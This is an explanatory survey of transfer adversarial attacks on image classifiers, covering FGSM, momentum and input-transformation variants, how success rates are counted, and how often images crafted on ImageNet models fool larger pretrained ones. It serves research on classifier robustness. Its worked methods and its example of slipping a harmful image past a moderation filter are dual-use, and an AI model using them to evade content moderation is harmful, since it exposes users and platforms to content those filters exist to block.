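# Transfer Attacks Against Foundation-Scale Image Classifiers

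## What is a transfer attack, and which classifiers count as foundation-scale?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "school bus". An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier returns the wrong label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial image using one classifier, the surrogate, and shows it to another, the target. The attacker has full access to the surrogate but not to the target. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trace the first reports of adversarial images to 2013 and the first work on transfer to the following three years.

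Transfer attacks are a natural concern in content moderation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes an uploader who wants a harmful image to pass an automated filter while people can still see what it shows. The uploader rarely has the filter's code, but anyone can download a small classifier and develop the attack on it.

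The usual small classifier has tens of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Many newer image models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and the largest have over two hundred times as many parameters. Whether an image made to fool a small classifier also fools a large one depends partly on how one defines "fool" and "large".

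### The attack

Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label and $f_s$ for the surrogate. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as a classifier's confidence in the correct label falls; the common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, define the adversarial image as the one with the largest loss among all images close enough to the original:

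$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_s(x'),\, y)$$

The condition under the "arg max" is the perturbation budget. The $\infty$ sign means that it limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Computers store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 16/255 throughout their benchmark. (Some studies limit the overall size of the change instead, with the $\ell_2$ norm, and budgets of the two kinds are not comparable.)

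The formula does not include the target, $f_t$. The attacker maximises the surrogate's loss within the budget and hopes that $f_t(x^{adv}) \neq y$. An ensemble attack optimises one image against several surrogates at once to rely less on any one of them.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model and follows its gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A query-based attack needs less access than this, but more than a transfer attack. The attacker sends the target many slightly different images and adjusts them using either the confidence scores or just the final label it returns. Zheng and colleagues group query-based and transfer attacks together as black-box attacks, and some methods combine the two by using a surrogate to choose which queries to try. A pure transfer attack needs no contact with the target until the attacker submits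 the finished image, so a defender can't detect it by watching for suspicious streams of queries.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label $t$, so that $f_t(x^{adv}) = t$, which is much harder. ImageNet has several fox classes, so an untargeted attack on a red fox succeeds if the target model predicts "grey fox", while a targeted attack might have to produce "school bus". Wang and colleagues use 10 optimisation steps for their untargeted attacks and 300 for their targeted ones. The success rate of one kind of attack therefore can't be used to estimate that of the other.

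### Counting successes

Zimmerli and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of images classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified after it. If a target classifies 860 of 1,000 clean images correctly and misclassifies 80 of those 860 after the attack, the success rate is 80/860, or 9.3%.

Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the target's error rate on the attacked images. This rate also counts the 140 images that the target got wrong before the attack. If all of them stay wrong, the result is 220/1,000, or 22%, more than double the earlier figure for the same attack and target.

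Their own results probably count some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. They made images on a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and tried them on other models, including one that had been through adversarial training (training on adversarial images made against the model as it learns). A basic iterative attack had a success rate of 7.5% on an ordinary vision transformer and 39.7% on the adversarially trained model. A much stronger attack raised the rate to 46.3% on the vision transformer, but only to 49.7% on the adversarially trained model. A rate that starts near 40% and rises so little under a better attack suggests that the model was already misclassifying many of the images, and adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on clean images.

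An attack can also correct some of the target's mistakes by accident. If 20 of the 140 original mistakes turn into right answers, the target gets 800 images right and its raw error drops to 20%, although the attack still broke 80 images. Researchers who have only the accuracy before and after the attack, and estimate the success rate as the relative drop, would get (860 − 800)/860, or 7.0%, instead of 9.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues checked this shortcut on 36 models and 19 attacks and found that it underestimated the success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average. Their attacks were masks, colour changes and similar edits that need no surrogate, so the size of the error may differ for transfer attacks, but the arithmetic is the same.

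A fourth measure is the fooling rate. Gu and colleagues take the adversarial images that fool the surrogate and calculate the share that also fool the target, although their glossary defines the term as the share of all images that the target misclassifies. Under the narrower definition, an attack that often fails on its own surrogate can still have a high fooling rate.

Some benchmarks avoid most of this by keeping only images that every model in the test classifies correctly when clean. Every target is then tested on the same images, and the raw error equals the attack success rate. However, this filtering favors easy images. Zheng and colleagues found that query-based attacks need more queries when an image is far from the model's decision boundary, the line where its answer would change. If the same holds for transfer attacks, filtering lowers the success rate.

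The filter probably lowers the success rate most for the best classifiers. The weakest model in the test determines which images survive, so a strong target loses many images it classified correctly, including those it only just got right. Suppose the filter cuts the 860 images in the example to 740 and removes 40 of the 80 broken images. The success rate then falls from 9.3% to 5.4%, even though the target hasn't changed.

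### Pretraining, and how an encoder becomes a classifier

Most large classifiers start as an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The encoder learns to produce useful features during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Encoders differ mainly in what their outputs are checked against during this stage.

In supervised pretraining, the training signal comes from class labels, as with ImageNet. Labelling images costs money, which limits the size of these datasets, but *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's private JFT collection had 300 million labelled images by 2017.

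Contrastive pretraining replaces labels with the captions that already accompany images on the web. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, is the standard example. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pulls the features of an image and its own caption together while pushing other captions away. For image features $e_k$ and caption features $t_k$ in one batch, the image half of the loss is

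$$\ell_k = -\log \frac{\exp(e_k \cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(e_k \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from near misses. SigLIP, a later family from Google, swaps this for a yes-or-no (sigmoid) loss on each pair.

Self-supervised pretraining uses neither labels nor captions. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two losses behind Meta's DINOv2. The first trains a "student" network to match, from a small crop of an image, a "teacher" network's output for the whole image. The second trains the student to match the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A separate branch, the masked autoencoder, hides most of the image (typically 75%) and trains the network to rebuild the pixels.

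Models trained without labels can still learn from ImageNet images. Siméoni and colleagues drew 10% of the training batches for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, from ImageNet-1K alone, without using its labels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, object that both DINO models also used benchmark images to search for similar training images. An ImageNet surrogate and a DINO target may therefore have learned from many of the same photographs.

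An encoder by itself names nothing. There are three common ways to get ImageNet labels out of it:

- A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples. Zimmerli and colleagues feed CLIP's text encoder the phrase "a photo of a" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, and the class whose text features lie closest to the image features wins. This requires a matching text encoder, so a purely self-supervised model can't do it without extra training.
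- A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains a single classification layer on top of it with ImageNet labels.
- Fine-tuning continues training the encoder's own weights on ImageNet, which changes the features as well as the final layer.

One encoder can therefore yield three different targets, so a result for "CLIP" or "DINOv2" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which target the researchers attacked.

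### How large is large?

Counts of training images come mostly from Zimmerli and colleagues; those for JFT and LVD-1689M are from Siméoni and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | What comes with each image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | one of 1,000 class labels |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | a label from a much longer list |
| LVD-142M | 142 million | nothing (used for DINOv2) |
| JFT | 300 million in 2017 | class labels |
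| LVD-1689M | 1.69 billion | nothing (used for DINOv3) |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | web caption |
| WebLI | 10 or 22 billion | web caption |

Sources disagree on the size of WebLI. Zimmerli and colleagues list 22 billion images, while *SigLIP2*, an online summary of the SigLIP 2 paper, gives 10 billion. The larger figure may count both images and captions.

It's also easy to confuse the number of distinct images with the number of image presentations, which counts repeats. Distinct images are the better measure of how varied the training was. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) calculates that the original vision transformers went through ImageNet-21K 90 times. That makes about 1.26 billion presentations, comparable to the size of a web-scale dataset, from only 14 million distinct images. *Perception Encoder* (2025), on a contrastive family from Meta,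 reports 5.4 billion training items and 86 billion presentations for its largest model.

Parameter counts can overstate the size of the image model being attacked. Zimmerli and colleagues list CLIP ViT-B/16 at 149.6 million parameters. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports 86 million in the standard version's image encoder and 63 million in its text encoder, which add up to almost exactly the listed figure, so that figure covers both encoders. A zero-shot classifier uses the text encoder only once, to turn class names into features, and the attacker's image never passes through it.

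| Model | Image encoder | Total with text model | Distinct pretraining images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | no text model | 1.2 million |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | no text model | 14 million |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 428 million | 400 million to 2.5 billion |
| EVA-02 CLIP L/14 | about 300 million | 428 million | 2 billion |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 631 million | 986 million | 5 billion |
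| SigLIP So400m | 417 million | 878 million | WebLI |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | about 400 million | 1.14 billion | WebLI |
| DINOv2-g | 1.14 billion | no text model | 142 million |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.88 billion | 2.35 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Pixio | 5.4 billion | no text model | 2 billion |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | no text model | 1.69 billion |
| Web-SSL | 7 billion | no text model | 2 billion |

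The totals for CLIP, EVA-02 and SigLIP also come from Zimmerli and colleagues. The encoder figures for CLIP L/14 and H/14 come from Yang and colleagues, who built Pixio, and are their counts for text-free models with the same architecture. The 417 million for SigLIP comes from a list of the encoders inside multimodal chat models in *On the Limits of Scale* (2026). That list includes Google's Gemma 3, whose 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions all contain the same frozen 417-million-parameter image encoder.

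SigLIP 2 So400m has more than a billion parameters, 258 million more than the first SigLIP, but its image encoder is no larger. The increase probably comes from its multilingual vocabulary of 256,000 text tokens, each of which needs its own row of parameters. Small models also have a large share of their parameters outside the image encoder. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) counts 93 million parameters in the image encoder of SigLIP B/16, against a published total of 203 million.

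"Foundation-scale" has no official threshold. A sensible one is an image encoder with about a billion parameters or more, pretrained on at least hundreds of millions of images. Four of the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested have published total parameter counts close to or above a billion: CLIP ViT-H/14, SigLIP 2 So400m, DINOv2-g and PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 2.9 billion. If only the image encoder counts, DINOv2-g is the only one that qualifies, since most of PaliGemma is a language model. DINOv2-g barely meets the data threshold, with 142 million images, and a stricter reading would exclude all 36 models.

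TIPSv2, a Google DeepMind encoder, is a similar borderline case. The supplement to *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that DINOv3 has six times as many parameters and was trained on fifteen times as many images, which implies that TIPSv2 has roughly 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 110 million images.

A model's family name doesn't indicate its size either. The EVA family includes an encoder with about a billion parameters and the much smaller EVA-02 L/14 in the table. Siméoni and colleagues trained a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, then distilled it by training smaller networks to copy its features. The next largest model has 841 million parameters. A row marked "DINOv3" in a robustness table could refer to any of these models.

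Differences in size also come with differences in the type of pretraining. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 encoder configurations, 43 of which learned from images paired with text. But DINOv3, Web-SSL and Pixio, all above five billion parameters, learned from images alone. Comparing one of them with a CLIP model changes the size, the training data and the training signal at once, so a difference in attack success could come from any of the three.

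## How is an adversarial image made on one model, and why would it fool another?

Most transfer attacks follow the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which has one number for every pixel value in the image. To increase the loss, the attacker raises pixel values where the gradient is positive and lowers them where it is negative. The attacks differ mainly in where they measure the gradient and how many measurements they combine.

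### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It measures the gradient once, on the clean image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, and discards its size. The size can be ignored because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so a value with a tiny gradient can move the full distance without reducing how far the others can move. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

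The loss of a deep network doesn't rise in a straight line for long. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps and measures the gradient again before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)\big)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\alpha$ is the step size (usually $\epsilon/T$), and $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any pixel value that has moved outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, each step changes a pixel value by 1.6/255.

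I-FGSM is much better than FGSM at fooling the surrogate but usually worse at fooling other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/255. They started from 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly, so the error rates below are also attack success rates.

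| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

They also varied the number of steps from one to ten. As it rose, I-FGSM's success on the other models gradually fell.

Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting in ordinary training. The attacker in effect trains an image on one model and hopes that it generalises to others. Each extra step fits the image more closely to the surrogate, including to details of its decision boundary that no other model shares. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found one such detail in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They varied a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions and plotted the labels that five ImageNet networks returned. VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels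 inside the region where it otherwise labelled the fish correctly. The other four networks had no such hole, so an image that ends up there fools only VGG-16. This example comes from a single photograph, but it shows how an adversarial image could overfit to its surrogate.

I-FGSM may also do worse on other models partly because it makes a smaller change to the image. FGSM always uses the whole budget, but I-FGSM's steps can cancel each other. If a pixel's gradient is positive in six of the ten steps and negative in four, the pixel ends up 3.2/255 from where it started, a fifth of the budget.

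The third attack in the table, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total $g_t$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big]$$

Dividing by the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of its absolute values) stops one step with a large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ controls how much earlier gradients count. At $\mu = 0$ the method is the same as I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ it adds up every gradient so far. Dong and colleagues found the best transfer near $\mu = 1$.

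Momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's success on the other models without weakening the attack on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues measured successive perturbations and found that their direction changed less with momentum. They suggest that steadier steps carry the image past holes like the one in VGG-16, but they note that steadier steps produce a larger overall perturbation, and their experiments don't separate these two effects.

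### Averaging over nearby and altered images

Momentum combines gradients from the steps already taken. An attacker can also compute gradients at several points before each step. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) observes that the methods that accumulate gradients from different points all transfer better than I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the current point. It proposes EMI-FGSM, which samples more points along the direction of the previous gradient.

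VMI-FGSM samples points around the current image in all directions. It calculates the difference between the average gradient in that neighbourhood and the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference as a correction. As Wang and colleagues write the update, the gradient at the image cancels out and only the average remains:

$$\bar{g}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \text{ near } x_t}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f_s(x'), y)\big]$$

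The attack then uses $\bar{g}_t$ in place of the single gradient in MI-FGSM. The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also uses the neighbourhood average, and it penalises pixels whose gradient sign keeps flipping between steps. Averaging over 20 points for ten steps takes 200 gradient calculations, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

Input transformations change the whole image before measuring the gradient. If $\mathcal{T}_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}_N$ are the altered versions, the attacker uses

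$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f_s(\mathcal{T}_i(x_t)), y\big)$$

The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) resizes the image by a random amount and pads it back to a fixed size. It draws one new version per step, and momentum averages the gradients across steps. The Translation Invariant Method (TIM) optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image, but saves time by blurring a single gradient instead of calculating one for every shift. The Scale Invariant Method (SIM) averages gradients over copies of the image whose pixel values are multiplied by different scale factors.

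The idea is that a perturbation that works only at one exact size or position depends on details of the surrogate. One that still works after a shift or a resize is more likely to fool a model that processes the image differently. An ensemble attack applies the same reasoning to models by averaging over several surrogates.

### Transfer between two linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues explained FGSM with a linear model, and their argument extends to two linear models. Suppose the surrogate and the target each compute a score by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding the results. The scores are $w_s \cdot x$ and $w_t \cdot x$, and each model gives the wrong label once its score passes a threshold. The surrogate's gradient is $w_s$, so FGSM adds $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_s)$ to the image.

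An attacker who had the target's own weights would add $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w_t)$ instead. Every pixel value would push the target's score up, for a total of

$$w_t \cdot \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_{t,i}| = \epsilon\,\|w_t\|_1$$

With the surrogate's signs, a pixel value pushes the target's score up by $\epsilon|w_{t,i}|$ where the two models' signs agree and down by the same amount where they disagree. Let $p$ be the share of $\|w_t\|_1$ that belongs to pixel values where the signs agree. The target's score then changes by

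$$w_t \cdot \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_s) = \epsilon\,\|w_t\|_1\, p - \epsilon\,\|w_t\|_1\,(1-p) = \epsilon\,\|w_t\|_1\,(2p-1)$$

At $p = 1$ the transferred attack is as strong as a white-box attack, and at $p = 0.5$ it has no effect. At $p = 0.55$, where the signs agree only slightly more often than chance, it has a tenth of the white-box effect.

A tenth of the white-box effect can be enough because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose every weight in the target is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the budget is 8/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A white-box step then raises the target's score by 4.7, and a transferred step with $p = 0.55$ raises it by 0.47. If the attacker instead moved each value up or down at random, nearly all the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.012, almost 40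 times less than with the transferred step. Liu and colleagues also found that random noise transferred far worse than gradient-based perturbations in real networks.

The target gives a wrong label when the change exceeds its margin $m$, the distance from the clean image's score to the threshold:

$$m < \epsilon\,\|w_t\|_1\,(2p-1)$$

In the example, the white-box attack succeeds on every image with a margin below 4.7, while the transferred attack succeeds only on images with a margin below 0.47. Doubling the budget doubles both thresholds.

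Unlike real networks, the toy model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Ten small steps therefore produce exactly the same image as one large step, and I-FGSM could never transfer worse than FGSM. In a deep network, the gradient changes between steps, and so does $p$. The toy model also has only two labels, while an ImageNet classifier has 1,000, so two models that both misclassify an image may assign different wrong labels.

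Measurements in *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) show that the value of $p$ at the clean image is, by itself, a poor guide to transfer. Jiang and Chen measured the cosine similarity between the signs of the surrogate's and the target's gradients, which equals $2p - 1$ if every pixel counts equally. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, random resizing raised this similarity by only 0.0053 on clean images, which corresponds to an increase in $p$ of less than 0.003, but it raised the success rate by almost 15 percentage points in their main test. Averaged over all ten steps of the attack, the similarity rose or fell together with the success rate for all eight surrogate–target pairs.

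### Why would two models agree?

Researchers have attributed transfer to aligned gradients, shared features and nearby decision boundaries. In the toy model, aligned gradients mean that $p$ is above 0.5, shared features are one reason $p$ is above 0.5, and the position of the boundary determines $m$. The explanations are therefore compatible, but they emphasize different properties of the target.

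Goodfellow and colleagues favour aligned gradients as the explanation for transfer. They argue that deep networks behave almost linearly and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, they made adversarial images of handwritten digits on a deep network and showed them to two simpler classifiers, one linear and one much less linear. When a simpler classifier and the deep network were both wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the less linear one 54.3% of the time.

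Liu and colleagues dispute that this extends to ImageNet. They found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities close to zero, although images made on one network often fooled the others. This weakens the claim that the models have learned nearly the same weights, but it doesn't rule out a small but useful alignment. In the toy model with equal-sized weights, $p = 0.55$ means a cosine similarity of just 0.1, which most readers would call close to zero.

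If transfer depends on gradient alignment, a larger target isn't automatically harder to fool. It is harder only if its gradients point in different directions from the surrogate's, and a different architecture or training signal could cause that at any size.

According to the shared-features explanation, a classifier can learn any pattern in its training data that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't notice and that a small perturbation can erase or imitate. If the surrogate and the target both learned to rely on the same fragile patterns, altering those patterns fools both models.

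This predicts less transfer to a target that learned from captions or unlabelled images, because its training did less to teach it the patterns that separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training the target on ImageNet labels afterwards could teach it some of those patterns. The prediction is less certain because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, adversarial images transfer even between models trained on separate sets of images. Web photographs probably contain many of the same fragile patterns as ImageNet, so a model trained on billions of them could have learned those patterns too.

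Liu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on decision boundaries. In the plots of the anemone fish, the regions where the five networks gave the correct answer had nearly the same outline, so an image pushed out of one region usually left the others too. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) describes two objections to this view. First, transfer rates change when the surrogate and the target swap roles, although similarity is symmetrical. Second, targeted and untargeted attacks transfer at different rates, although models with matching boundaries should also agree on the wrong label.

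Katzir and Elovici reply that an adversarial image fools the target if one of the target's boundaries lies between that image and the clean one, regardless of overall similarity. This is true almost by definition, so it explains little unless we also know what determines the boundary's position. They say the position depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random initial weights.

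Their experiment suggests that the choice of image strongly affects whether an attack transfers. They trained a surrogate and 100 targets on handwritten digits, with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits and calculated the share of targets that each version fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all the images, but averaged only 0.02 among versions of the same digit. Only some digits were easy to attack in almost any way, as one would expect if margins matter. The experiment used a method that places images just past the surrogate's boundary, so stronger perturbations might behave differently.

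On this account, a large target resists transfer if its margins are wide relative to its sensitivity to pixel changes. More training data could widen the margins by making the model more accurate, but a larger network could also be more sensitive, so the net effect of size is uncertain. None of the three explanations implies that the number of parameters matters in itself. The evidence for all three explanations comes from handwritten digits and ImageNet networks, so applying them to foundation-scale classifiers is an inference.

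### How much depends on the attack

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks under one set of conditions. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and, for the iterative methods, ten steps. The table shows the results on the surrogate, on VGG-16 and on an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). DIM, TIM and SIM all include momentum.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
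|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| TIM | 97.8% | 57.9% | 15.3% |
| SIM | 100.0% | 70.2% | 24.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 100.0% | 84.7% | 25.2% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

These figures are raw error rates, which make the weak attacks look better than they are. Suppose the ViT misclassifies 5% of the clean images and still gets all of those wrong under attack. Then I-FGSM fools the ViT on only 2.6% of the images it originally got right, and GRA fools it on 43.5%. GRA's lead over I-FGSM grows from sixfold in the table to more than sixteenfold.

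The ViT, the surrogate and the budget are the same in every row. The ViT resists more than 90% of the images made with I-FGSM but fewer than 10% of those made with OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, which combines image transformations with random perturbations. A target can therefore look resistant simply because the attack was weak, and the same caution applies to a billion-parameter target. TA-Bench, which the next section covers, also compares weak and strong attacks. The ViT here is not a foundation-scale classifier, however, so the success rate of OPS on one may differ from the 90.6% measured here.

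An attack's success on the surrogate doesn't show whether it transfers poorly. FGSM fools the surrogate half as often as I-FGSM but fools both targets more often, and GRA fools the surrogate slightly less often than I-FGSM but fools the ViT six times as often. Newer attacks aren't reliably better either. AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, fools the ViT 15.1% of the time, less than half as often as VMI-FGSM, from 2021. Wang and colleagues blame this on researchers who compared their new attacks with weak or badly chosen baselines.

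MEF, the strongest gradient-averaging attack in the benchmark, reaches 68.4% on the ViT. It searches for flat regions, where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the image changes a little. This fits the boundary explanation, because an image in the middle of a wide region still works when the target's boundary differs from the surrogate's by enough to defeat an image in a narrow region.

Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 14.5% for MI-FGSM from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a ViT, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, while Jiang and Chen report 34.9% for the same nominal settings. Jiang and Chen also found similar gaps between two software libraries. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, MI-FGSM from an adversarially trained surrogate had a success rate of 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other. The libraries differ in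 their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the surrogate, target, budget and attack all appear to match.

### When random resizing makes the attack weaker

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding random resizing to MI-FGSM almost doubled its success rate on the ViT, from 14.5% to 27.5%. Many later attacks include this step by default. Jiang and Chen found that it helps with ordinary surrogates but often hurts with robust (adversarially trained) ones.

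They made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one ordinary and one robust, and tested them on four ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. Random resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the robust one, where the rate fell on all four targets. These success rates are also raw error rates. The robust surrogate still did better, but resizing reduced its lead from 32.0 percentage points to 7.1.

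A small amount of adversarial training reversed the effect of resizing. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training budget, with Swin-B as the target. Resizing added 13.0 points with the ordinary model, but subtracted 5.5 points with a model trained at 0.5/255 and 12.5 points with one trained at 2/255. With a ViT as the target, the loss was clear only at budgets of 2/255 and above.

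They then tested resizing and shifting separately, because resizing and padding an image also shifts it. With robust surrogates, resizing caused a drop of 9.7 points and shifting a drop of 2.3. With ordinary surrogates, both helped.

Jiang and Chen attribute this to noise in the gradient. An ordinary ResNet-50's gradient changes direction a lot when the image changes by as little as 1/255, and averaging the gradient over resized versions of the image smooths out much of that noise. Resizing also distorts the gradient, but for an ordinary surrogate the smoothing helps more than the distortion hurts. A robust model's gradient barely changes between neighbouring images, so there is little noise to remove, but resizing still distorts the gradient.

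Their measurements mostly support this. They averaged the gradient over 20 random resizes and compared the result with the gradient on the clean image. Resizing distorted the gradient by almost the same amount for both surrogates, 93% of its length for the ordinary model and 92% for the robust one. But averaging reduced the variance to about 6% of its original level for the ordinary model and raised it to 138% for the robust one. The exception is a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. Its gradients are as noisy as an ordinary model's, so resizing should help, but it made the attack 6.6 points worse.

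The effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a dataset of much smaller images. None of the ImageNet targets was a foundation-scale classifier, so it is unknown how much random resizing would weaken an attack on one. Still, anyone who attacks a large model from a robust surrogate and leaves random resizing on by default may be using a weaker attack than the surrogate allows, and so overestimating the target's resistance.

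## How often do images made on ImageNet models fool large web-pretrained classifiers?

Five studies from 2021 to 2023 test parts of this question. None reports a success rate for a target known to have both a billion-parameter image encoder and web-scale pretraining, so any figure for a foundation-scale classifier is an inference from smaller models. Against targets with a few hundred million parameters, success rates range from about 5% to almost 70%, depending on the attack, the surrogate and the dataset.

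### Vision transformers and Big Transfer models

Mahmood and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of large pretrained targets, reported in the supplement to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They attacked ordinary ResNets, vision transformers up to ViT-L/16, and Google's Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are very wide ResNets. The transformers and BiT models were pretrained on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on the dataset used in the test.

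The largest model, BiT-M-R152x4, has about 940 million parameters. It was one of the study's ImageNet models and classified 85.3% of clean images correctly. It almost meets the size threshold for a foundation-scale classifier, but its 14 million pretraining images are far too few to qualify.

Mahmood and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, only partly support their claim that transfer between the three families is low. The table gives the share of images, made with ten steps of MI-FGSM and a budget of about 8/255, that fooled each target.

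| Surrogate | ResNet-164 | BiT-M-R101x3 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 87.2% | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.0% | 51.4% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 19.9% | 62.0% | 75.5% |

These figures are error rates, but they are probably close to the attack success rates. ResNet-164 classifies 93.8% of clean test images correctly, yet its accuracy on one set of attacked images was 97.8%. This suggests that the test left out images the model already got wrong.

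ResNet-56, a small classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, stands in here for an ImageNet-sized surrogate. Images made on it fooled another ordinary ResNet 87.2% of the time, but ViT-L/16 only 5.2% of the time. The same attack did somewhat better on CIFAR-100, fooling ViT-L/16 13.6% of the time and BiT-M-R101x3 20.5% of the time.

Images made on ViT-B/32, a smaller transformer, fooled ViT-L/16 75.5% of the time (bottom row), so ViT-L/16 isn't hard to fool in general. They also fooled BiT-M-R101x3 more often than images from a smaller BiT model did, even though both BiT models are convolutional networks. One possible reason is that ViT-B/32 was trained on ImageNet-21K, like both targets but unlike ResNet-56. But BiT-M-R50x1 was also trained on ImageNet-21K, and its images fooled ViT-L/16 only 5.7% of the time, so shared pretraining data isn't enough by itself.

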